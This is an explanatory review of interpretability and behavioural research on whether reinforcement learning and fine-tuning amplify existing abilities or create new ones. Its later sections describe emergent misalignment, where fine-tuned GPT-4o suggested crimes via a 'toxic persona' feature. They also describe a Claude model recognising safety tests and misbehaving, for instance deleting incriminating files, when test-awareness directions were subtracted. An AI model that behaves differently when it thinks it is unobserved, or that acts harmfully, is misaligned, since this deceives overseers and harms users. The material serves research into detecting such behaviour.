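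The averages also hide how the hybrid's recovery varies with model size and problem difficulty. On MATH-500, the hybrid reproduced nearly all of the 9 points that training added in the smallest RL pair, but missed 14 of the 35 points added in the 32B pair. On the easier GSM8K, the 32B hybrid recovered 94% of the gap. Simple reuse of this kind seems to explain a smaller share of the gain when training adds more on harder problems, though the rest could come from finer timing rather than new steps.

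A low figure for distillation doesn't prove that there are new mechanisms either. The researchers acknowledge that their vectors may capture distillation's changes poorly. Still, their Llama result, in which the hybrid recovered almost nothing, fits the backtracking study, where steering the same base model failed to produce backtracking.

### Damage to old circuits and stronger connections

Two other studies compare training methods at the level of circuits. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (ICML 2026) examines why reinforcement learning tends to preserve a model's earlier skills better than SFT does. It describes training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a science task with each method and measuring how much the circuits for earlier skills deteriorated.

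SFT and reinforcement learning did similar damage when the model had learned only a little of the new task. As it learned more, SFT began to reorganise the old circuits, while reinforcement learning left them comparatively stable. The model also learned the new task faster with SFT, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* notes that it may learn the task less fully with reinforcement learning.

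In this experiment, the outputs of the model trained with reinforcement learning changed more, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after training. This conflicts with the common explanation that reinforcement learning keeps a model's outputs closer to where they started. A small change in outputs is therefore not a reliable sign of a small change in circuits.

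The result fits the amplification claim but tests only part of it, because training could preserve every old circuit and still add a new one. The circuits are also large, with about 265 of the model's 576 heads after SFT and 295 after reinforcement learning, so they would share many heads by chance.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured the strength of connections instead. They compared four models of about seven billion parameters, all already trained with SFT, before and after the last stage of training. For three models, this stage was online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it has just written. For the fourth, it was DPO. They used plain EAP to score the edges between whole attention layers and MLP layers, and defined activation intensity as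 the average size of the scores.

Intensity usually rose after online reinforcement learning. For two of the models, the researchers could analyse up to half the average answer length, where intensity rose by 2% to 20%, depending on the model and the problems. The scores were also spread more evenly over the edges. DPO did not consistently increase intensity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model has to use pathways that SFT had left dormant when it samples its own answers.

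Like the circuit distance that Chen and colleagues used, this average can't distinguish strengthened old connections from strong new ones. The analysis also includes only problems that a model solved both before and after training, which favours continuity by excluding everything the model had newly learned to solve. Only one model was trained with DPO, so the apparent difference between training methods could be due to differences between the models.

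### Rewards that carry no information

Training with meaningless rewards provides evidence that reinforcement learning can draw on what a model already has. Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correct answers.

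Under random rewards, a correct answer is as likely as a wrong one to get a positive advantage $A_i$ in the GRPO formula. The model can't learn any mathematics from the reward, so any improvement must have come from the model itself or from how the algorithm handles its answers.

Qwen improved much more than the Llama and OLMo-2 models, which improved little or got worse. But Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations.

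- GRPO limits how far each update can change a token's probability. This clipping may favour what the model already tends to write, which for Qwen includes solving problems in the style of computer code.
- The model may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%.
- Stronger models may benefit whatever their family. On this view, the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and some models outside the Qwen family improve as well.

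The review leaves the question open because the experiments behind these explanations used different prompts, models and clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting model by training two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. One changed more than the other. Another test used strings of random tokens as problems, and the results of training differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly. The proposed explanation is that the instruction alone can bring out useful habits, which some random updates then reinforce. That would be amplification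 without teaching, and it would not be limited to Qwen.

### Memorised answers in Qwen

If Qwen had memorised the tests, reinforcement learning was partly amplifying its memory of them. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version trained with spurious rewards. They first tracked perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, during training with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell for the answers but rose for the full text. In Llama and OLMo-2, it rose for both.

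They then copied activity from the trained Qwen model into the base model, one layer at a time, and traced the retrieval of memorised answers mainly to the MLPs in layers 18 to 20. To test this, they put the base model's MLP weights back into selected layers of the trained model. They used questions that Qwen had got wrong before training and right afterwards.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
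| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Base model | 78% | 50% |

On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark that the model is unlikely to have seen, accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers restored. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed a similar pattern on MATH-500, and Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of having memorised questions.

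In the last row of the table, the base model answered 78% of the MATH-500 questions correctly, although the researchers had selected questions that it got wrong. It could evidently solve most of them on another attempt, so training probably produced many of the "new" successes by making the model more reliable. When Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, accuracy on MinervaMath was 46%, slightly below the base model's, so those layers were not enough on their own to improve it.

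In a more selective test, the researchers weakened the relevant neurons only when a probe indicated that the model was about to retrieve a memorised answer. This removed 19 of 128 new successes on MATH-500 (about 15%) and none on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, which suggests that the shortcut is real but, by this test, explains only a small share of the new successes. The small gains on LiveMathBench came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers attribute these gains to better formatting and to skills the model already had.

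This is amplification, but it gives little reassurance about reasoning, because a stored answer doesn't help with a new problem. Memorised questions could also have made the base models easier to steer in the hybrid experiments of Venhoff and colleagues, where the RL models all started from Qwen2.5 and the tests were all public by 2021. But memorisation can't explain the whole difference between RL and distillation, because the distilled 32B model had the same base and the same tests.

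### The models and problems behind the evidence

All of these comparisons include Qwen models except the study of backtracking, which used a single Llama model. The largest models in the circuit studies have 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues say that memory limits kept them from using models larger than 7 billion. Venhoff and colleagues were able to study models of up to 32 billion parameters by working with categories of sentences instead of tracing circuits, so their largest models provide no evidence about individual heads or edges.

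The studies also start from different models. The hybrids and the backtracking study started from base models, while Park et al. and Zhang et al. started from models that had already undergone instruction tuning or SFT. That earlier post-training may have built some of what they count as already present.

Nearly all the evidence about new abilities concerns mathematics, which pretraining covers unusually well. Qwen2.5-Math had extra pretraining on mathematics, and most of the base models in the hybrid experiments already solved more than half of the GSM8K problems. Venhoff and colleagues note that their categories lean towards mathematical reasoning, which makes the method hard to test on other subjects. None of these studies trained a model on a skill known to be missing from its pretraining. Experiments that withhold a skill from pretraining, or that check whether the base model succeeds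 at least once in many attempts (pass@k), address that case more directly.

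## Skills left out of pretraining: tests with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Some researchers have withheld skills from pretraining or invented tasks that no pretrained model had seen. In several of these experiments, reinforcement learning taught a model to combine abilities it already had to solve problems it had almost never solved before. When the model lacked those basic abilities, reinforcement learning usually failed.

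Almost all of this evidence is behavioural. It shows which problems a model could solve before and after training, but not which circuits the model used. Fine-tuning can produce a new ability from existing components, so learning a skill left out of pretraining doesn't by itself refute the amplification claim.

### Three kinds of absence

A skill can be missing from pretraining in three ways:

- The whole skill is absent if pretraining covered neither the skill nor the parts it depends on.
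- A combination is absent if the model learned the parts but never saw them used together. For example, a model might have practised problems with up to ten arithmetic steps but none with fifteen.
- The facts are absent if the model has the right procedure but lacks information it needs. A model that can reverse a word still can't apply "func_16" to it without knowing what func_16 means.

If pretraining left out only a combination of skills, fine-tuning can still reuse much of what the model learned. If it left out only facts, fine-tuning can store new associations without changing the procedure. Leaving out a whole skill is the hardest test for the amplification claim, but also the hardest to arrange, because any model that can read the question has already learned a great deal.

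### Checking that something is absent

The surest way to check that a skill was left out of pretraining is to pretrain a model from scratch on controlled text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using models of 100 million parameters and choosing the number of reasoning steps and the setting of every problem. Such models are small because pretraining is expensive.

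Researchers can also pretrain on public data and search it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) used public mathematics datasets whose solutions have recognisable formats, so they could match each of the model's answers to the dataset it resembled. A search easily finds an exact phrase or format, but it can miss the same skill expressed in other words.

If a model's training data are secret, researchers can invent something new to test it on. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, gave meaningless names such as func_16 to 25 functions that transform strings of text. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, turned the rules of an old computer game into a new programming language. The names and syntax are certain to be new, but the operations behind them may not be. Yuan's functions include reversing a string and removing its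 vowels, which are common programming exercises.

A model's failure to produce a correct answer is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill. The prompt format may disrupt its output, as chat format did with the base models in the cue-following experiments. The model may also succeed so rarely that a short test misses every success.

### Rare successes and pass@k

To look for rare successes, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. They collect $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. For one problem, the estimate is

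$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. The researchers then average the result over all problems.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 of 1,000 attempts.

| Attempts allowed ($k$) | 1 | 8 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 0.5% | 3.9% | 49.7% | 97.3% |

With eight attempts, this model would probably fail every time and appear unable to solve the problem, but with 128 attempts it would solve it at least once about half the time. Even 128 straight failures don't prove that a model lacks the skill, because a model with a 2% success rate would fail that many times in a row about 7.5% of the time.

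A large $k$ can also make a model look better than it is, because the model may guess the right answer in one of its $k$ attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

### Whether reinforcement learning exceeds the base model

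*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics experiments started with base models, mainly Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, but also Llama-3.1-8B. The programming and image experiments started with models that had already had some post-training.

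The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems, both on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
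|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became much more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell slightly. The evidence that training narrows a model's range is weaker than the evidence that it fails to widen it. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model.

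The starting models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those.

The researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes to rule out guessing. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one valid solution. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figure was 5 of 6, with one unclear case left out. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

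These results fit the amplification claim, but the choice of test limits what they can show. Qwen2.5-7B reached 96.2% on MATH-500 with 256 attempts, which left little room for training to add a new skill. Yuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning gives a model little incentive to learn something it can already do after enough attempts. Wang and colleagues had made much the same objection to testing circuits on name-matching.

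The best-known reply is *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which ran reinforcement learning for longer. According to Sun and colleagues, it extended what models could do on puzzles with letters drawn on a grid, where the base model performed poorly. They add that *ProRL* trained on a large mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to tell why the new ability appeared. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond what its base model can do.

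### One format wins

*Echo Chamber* shows how reinforcement learning selects among behaviours a model has already learned. Zhao and colleagues pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and various mixtures of three sets of solved problems. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in two different styles of code, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K, mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

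Within the first pass over the problems, the 150M model pretrained on all three sets was writing almost every answer in TinyGSM's format, and its accuracy rose fastest during the same period. By the end of training, pass@64 had fallen slightly because the model had mostly stopped using the other formats.

Reinforcement learning usually favored the format that worked best in the base model, but not always. One 150M base model wrote 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and training shifted it to TinyGSM's. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the base model used the formats in similar proportions, but training shifted it to OpenMathInstruct1's format and its accuracy fell. Reinforcement learning can therefore amplify the worse of two methods the base model uses.

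Model size also affected which format took over. After identical pretraining, the 150M model converged on TinyGSM's code, while the 1B model converged on ordinary language, even though that was initially its least common format and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate. Researchers who studied only the smaller model could have predicted that one format would take over in the larger model, but not which one.

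Training on the easy problems in GSM8K also improved the 1B models on the harder problems in MATH-500. The gain was about 10 points in the three models whose pretraining included OpenMathInstruct2, and 4 to 5 points in the two without it. Because every format came from pretraining, the results apply only to skills that pretraining covered and can't show what reinforcement learning does when none of the known methods works.

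### More steps and new settings

Zhang and colleagues withheld specific parts of a skill to test this. Their artificial word problems involve quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of animals in different parts of a zoo. Problems that need more arithmetic operations are harder. An answer counts as correct only if every step and the final number are right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

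In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used GRPO to train it on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. The model knew the individual operations from pretraining but had never seen more than 10 of them combined in one problem.

| Operations in test problem | Base model with 128 attempts | What reinforcement learning changed |
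|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solved almost all | Higher pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11–14 | Solved some | Higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 |
| 15–20 | Solved almost none | Higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 |

Pass@128 rose by as much as 42 points. The top row matches Yue and colleagues' findings, while in the bottom row the model seems to acquire a new ability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides of the debate tested different kinds of problem. In their account, reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only if pretraining left room for improvement and the training problems are hard but still within reach.

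In another experiment, the researchers varied how often one setting appeared in pretraining. The pretraining data included problems of every length in a familiar setting, but only two-operation problems in the rare one. They then used GRPO to train the model equally on both settings, with problems of up to 20 operations.

Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to the rare setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, or about 100 million of the 10 billion pretraining tokens, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, with gains of up to 60 points in pass@128.

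The failure at 0.1% contrasts with the counting experiments of Jain and colleagues, where supervised fine-tuning could teach a skill that was equally rare in pretraining. The tasks and frequencies aren't strictly comparable, but a plausible reason for the difference is that supervised fine-tuning shows the model correct answers, while reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until the model produces one itself.

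### Combining invented functions

Yuan and colleagues tested combinations of functions in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first taught it what each of the 25 functions does. They had the model write solutions with the function's definition in the prompt, kept the correct solutions, and deleted the definitions. They then fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to remember each function from its name.

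In the next stage, the model saw only function names, as in func_2(func_16(x)). The researchers trained it on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of others. They compared reinforcement learning with repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
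| Fine-tuning on correct answers to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on a mixture of single functions and pairs also raised accuracy on problems combining four functions from 1% to about 15%. On problems combining five, this model's lead over the model from the first stage grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On mathematics benchmarks, Yue and colleagues had instead found that the trained model's lead shrank as attempts increased.

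The ability also transferred to Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. On three-number problems, a model that had learned Countdown's basic skills scored about 17%. The same model scored 35% after reinforcement learning on the string functions, with no Countdown problems in that training. A model with the string training but no basic Countdown skills failed completely.

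These results are good evidence that the model's behaviour changed a lot, but it's less clear that it could never combine functions before. Before the second stage, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the combination entirely, often applying only one function. The 116,000 fine-tuning examples each involved a single function, so they may have taught the model to stop after one. Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated this error, possibly by restoring an ability the original Llama already had. Testing the original model on nested functions, with their definitions shown, would help settle the question.

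The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also confounded by the learning rate, which was 20 times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. Jain and colleagues found that the learning rate alone could change what a model learned. One supervised method did badly in this experiment, but supervised training may still be able to teach models to combine functions.

### When combination fails

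Reinforcement learning was less successful in *OMEGA* (2025). Models trained on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

*Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chained together several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When supervised training included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without two-part chains in supervised training, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan's results.

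The difficulty of the training problems may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues included the shortest combinations, which their model sometimes solved, while *Select and Improve* started reinforcement learning with combinations of three parts. A model that never completes a chain receives no reward for it. *OMEGA* left combined problems out of training, so training did not directly reward combining skills.

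*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on the skills separately may not be enough for tasks that combine them. It recommends that developers prioritise problems with several checkable steps.

### From zero to nearly perfect

The most striking result comes from DELTA, a set of programming tasks by Sun and colleagues. Some use a language based on the 2010 game Manufactoria, in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, or send the robot down a different path. In the main experiment, the factory had to accept only tapes that contained a given sequence of colours.

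Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. These 12,800 failures make an average success rate above about 0.02% unlikely. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only complete solutions, made no progress.

Sun and colleagues instead first rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed. This taught it to write partly correct programs, though fewer than 1% of its attempts were complete solutions. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly. By the end, the model solved every problem in the test set.

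This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model a task it never solved in a large sample of attempts, but weaker evidence that the model started without any of the relevant component skills. The prompt explained the language, so the model didn't need to know the syntax already. The researchers compare the puzzles to building finite-state automata, simple machines that read one symbol at a time and are a standard topic in computer science. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had also been through extensive post-training, which may have taught it some of the component skills.

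Another result suggests that the model built on related skills. The researchers replaced the partial rewards with training on easier puzzles, followed by one of two intermediate sets of similar difficulty. Puzzles about recognising colour patterns prepared the model well for the final task, but puzzles that treated the colours as digits and compared numbers did not. Recognising colour patterns has much more in common with the final task of finding a sequence of colours, so one would expect this difference if learning depended on reusing skills.

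On a harder set of Manufactoria puzzles, partial rewards under this method rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution.

In a separate set of tasks, the model had to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving shapes. After training on individual features, such as gravity or a moving container, it solved 60–70% of the problems for several new combinations of these features, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

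### Supplying the missing parts with supervised training

Supervised training can teach a model skills that reinforcement learning can't find. In Yuan's experiment, it taught the model what the function names meant, and in *Select and Improve* it provided the first examples of combination. Distillation provides whole solutions from another model. In tests by Yue and colleagues, a 7B model distilled from R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts they plotted, unlike the models they trained with reinforcement learning. This result agrees with the contrast Venhoff and colleagues found in their hybrid experiments.

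Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, an extra stage of next-token training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They used problems with 11 to 14 operations and held total compute constant. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. On those problems, the best results came from using most of the compute for reinforcement learning, after mid-training had given the model some practice with longer chains.

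These experiments don't show where the model stores the new material. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) studies this for facts by tracking what it calls knowledge circuits through continual pretraining, in which a model continues to train on new text. A knowledge circuit is a part of the model that should be able to reproduce the full model's answers about a body of knowledge. Earlier work on these circuits covered only knowledge the model already stored.

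Circuits for facts are only partly relevant to new skills. A model could learn the capital of an invented country without learning a new way to retrieve facts. It could store one new association and retrieve it with the attention heads it already uses for real countries.

### New behaviour with old circuits

Yuan's task shows how a model could gain a new ability with very little internal change. To solve func_2(func_16(x)), the model can apply func_16, write down the result, and then apply func_2 to that result. Because each step starts from written text and applies only one function, the model can use the same circuit several times in one answer. Reinforcement learning might only need to teach the model to continue until it has applied every function.

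*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* makes a similar argument in general terms, explaining gains on unfamiliar problems as new combinations of reusable skills. But its modules are steps in the model's written reasoning, not attention heads or MLP layers, so showing that a model reuses those steps doesn't show that it reuses a circuit.

A model could learn a different way to solve the same problems without solving any new ones, so flat pass@k scores don't prove that it still uses its old circuits. In *Echo Chamber*, small models switched from one format to another, which their scores alone would not have revealed.

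Most of the successes depended on parts the model already had, as the amplification claim predicts. The string training helped with Countdown only when the model knew the basic skills, and the rare setting needed some coverage in pretraining. But GRPO would produce the same pattern whatever the circuits were like, because it learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If a model lacks a skill entirely and always fails at it, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward can't teach it, even if the network could learn it from worked examples. The failures are therefore better evidence about how reinforcement learning finds solutions than about whether fine-tuning can build a new mechanism.

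## What is known from inside frontier-scale post-training

Developers now post-train frontier models, the most capable at any given time, for much longer and on more varied tasks than any of the circuit studies did. Most of what researchers know about the inside of these models comes from comparing features, which are directions in a model's activity that match recognisable concepts. In GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, training made some known features more active and others less active. But researchers measured only features in a dictionary they had fixed beforehand, and this method is much better at finding amplification than at finding anything new.

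### Budgets, breadth and mid-training

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes unusually detailed figures. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU hours for pretraining, 119,000 for adapting the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which is about 0.2% of the total. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining budget. These figures probably exaggerate the increase somewhat, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours probably exclude the GPU hours used to train those models.

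Other developers may spend less. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open 32-billion-parameter model, reports that post-training took about nine days and that pretraining still took most of the GPU hours. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, had "substantial post-training", but that phrase can't be converted into a share of compute.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, reason that the effects of fine-tuning should be limited in scope because it uses far less compute than pretraining. That argument is weaker for a fine-tuning budget of 10% than for one of 0.2%, although a long run can still use its compute to strengthen existing circuits.

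Frontier post-training also covers many more tasks. For V3.2, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and agentic search, in which a model looks things up over many steps. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning on reasoning, tool use and human preferences together. The tool-use training drew on over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. Chhabra and colleagues, by comparison, trained GPT-2 small on sentences of a single kind.

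This mixture makes it hard to apply the earlier results. Venhoff and colleagues found good evidence of reuse after reinforcement learning but much less after distillation, and V3.2 was trained with both. When a component changes during such a run, it is also unclear which of the many tasks caused the change.

Mid-training makes it unclear where the base model ends. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports adding examples of agentic work during mid-training, so the model had trained on such work before post-training began. A study that used the mid-trained checkpoint as its base model would count any tool-use circuit in it as already present. The boundary is also unclear for V3.2, because DeepSeek trained an existing base checkpoint on another 943.7 billion tokens before post-training to adapt it to a new form of attention. That is about three times as many tokens as the Pythia models were trained on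 in all of pretraining.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) produced the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using about 6,000 examples at a time. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

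To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), as Venhoff and colleagues did. They trained it on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's pretraining data. An SAE approximates the residual stream $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is the fixed direction of one feature, and $f_j$ is how active that feature is on the current token. This SAE had 2.1 million features, with only a few active at once.

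The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and took the 1,000 features whose average activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each feature and found ten that strongly affected how often it gave misaligned answers. Adding any of the ten made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

The strongest feature, called "toxic persona," responds in pretraining text mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. The increase in its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers on the test.

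The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned many personas in pretraining, and that training on bad answers makes the misaligned personas more active because those personas make such answers more likely. If so, fine-tuning amplified something the model had already learned. The effect was easy to reverse, as further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. No single feature explained all the changes in behavior. The toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm could cause factual errors.

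The features came from models that were already misaligned, so they could describe the result of training without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a small set of persona directions before any misaligned training. It then tests whether the behaviour depends on those directions and whether they are enough to produce it, with random directions as controls. This design tests the amplification claim better because the choice of directions can't depend on what training did.

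*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the features' origin in pretraining. In four open-weight models, fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Pretraining data therefore contain text that could give rise to the features, but showing that the features depend on it would require removing it and pretraining again.

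GPT-4o was a frontier model, but this fine-tuning was not frontier-scale post-training. It was a brief run on a few thousand examples, and the comparison starts from a version that had already been through OpenAI's post-training. Wang and colleagues make the same point and warn that longer and broader training might require other tools. Emergent misalignment is also a disposition, like following cues, so studying it reveals little about how a model acquires a skill.

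### Features across the post-training of Claude

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report published with the model, covers a real post-training run. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from partway through post-training, then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. The researchers ranked features by how much their average activity changed between the two on several sets of prompts.

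Feature activity changed most notably on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, such as by letting it delete incriminating files. Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most. In one set of these tests, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the features were not simply responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. Two features that decreased respond to mystical, often harmful AI personas and to jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

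Anthropic then subtracted individual directions to see whether the model's behaviour depended on them. It tested the four features in the first row of the table below and ten other directions related to fiction or testing. On 100 scenarios of this kind, the unaltered model said more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved.

| Direction subtracted | Remarks about being tested | Misaligned actions |
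|---|---|---|
| Features for fake content, fiction, machine-generated text, and AI safety, and ten related directions | Less common with every direction | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Ten random features | Smaller decrease | 0% |

The random features served as a control, showing that disturbing the model by the same amount was not enough to cause misbehaviour. The effect also depended on the scenario. In a set of scenarios about financial crimes, the model never misbehaved, whichever direction the researchers subtracted. Without steering, the four features' activity was only weakly related to whether the model would misbehave.

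Anthropic suggests that the model may already have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition then became more prominent, which would fit the amplification claim. However, the comparison doesn't include the base model, so it can't show whether the ability came from pretraining or from the first part of post-training. The scenarios also closely resemble some that Anthropic used in training, so the model could have learned from those what such tests look like.

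Later system cards report using features more for monitoring. *Section 4b*, part of an independent summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that sampled transcripts during post-training and used features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Neither example involves comparing the model with its base version.

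Another page of the same summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists as a limitation that a feature's effect can change during post-training. This matters for all these comparisons because a feature may be equally active in two snapshots but have different effects. Ward and colleagues found something similar in a smaller model, where a direction from the base model caused backtracking only after fine-tuning.

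### What a fixed dictionary can miss

An SAE describes a model's activity using only the directions the SAE learned in training. If further training of the model adds a new direction, the SAE has no feature for it. Some of the new activity ends up in the reconstruction error (the difference between the real activity and the SAE's description of it), and some ends up in old features that point in similar directions.

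For example, suppose a model's activation on some prompt is (1, 0), and the SAE has one relevant feature, with direction (1, 0) and activation 1. Fine-tuning then adds one unit of a new feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), so the model's activation becomes (1.6, 0.8). The SAE can best approximate this as 1.6 units of the old feature, with an error of 0.8. Researchers who ranked features by growth would report that the old feature had grown by 60%, although all of the change came from the new one.

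Researchers can check whether an SAE is missing new features by measuring its reconstruction error. Anthropic found that its SAE reconstructed other snapshots about as accurately as the one it was trained on, which makes a large set of new features less likely. But a feature that is active on only a few tokens would hardly affect the average error. OpenAI's SAE was also trained on pretraining text, where features that matter only in conversations with an assistant might be too rare for it to learn.

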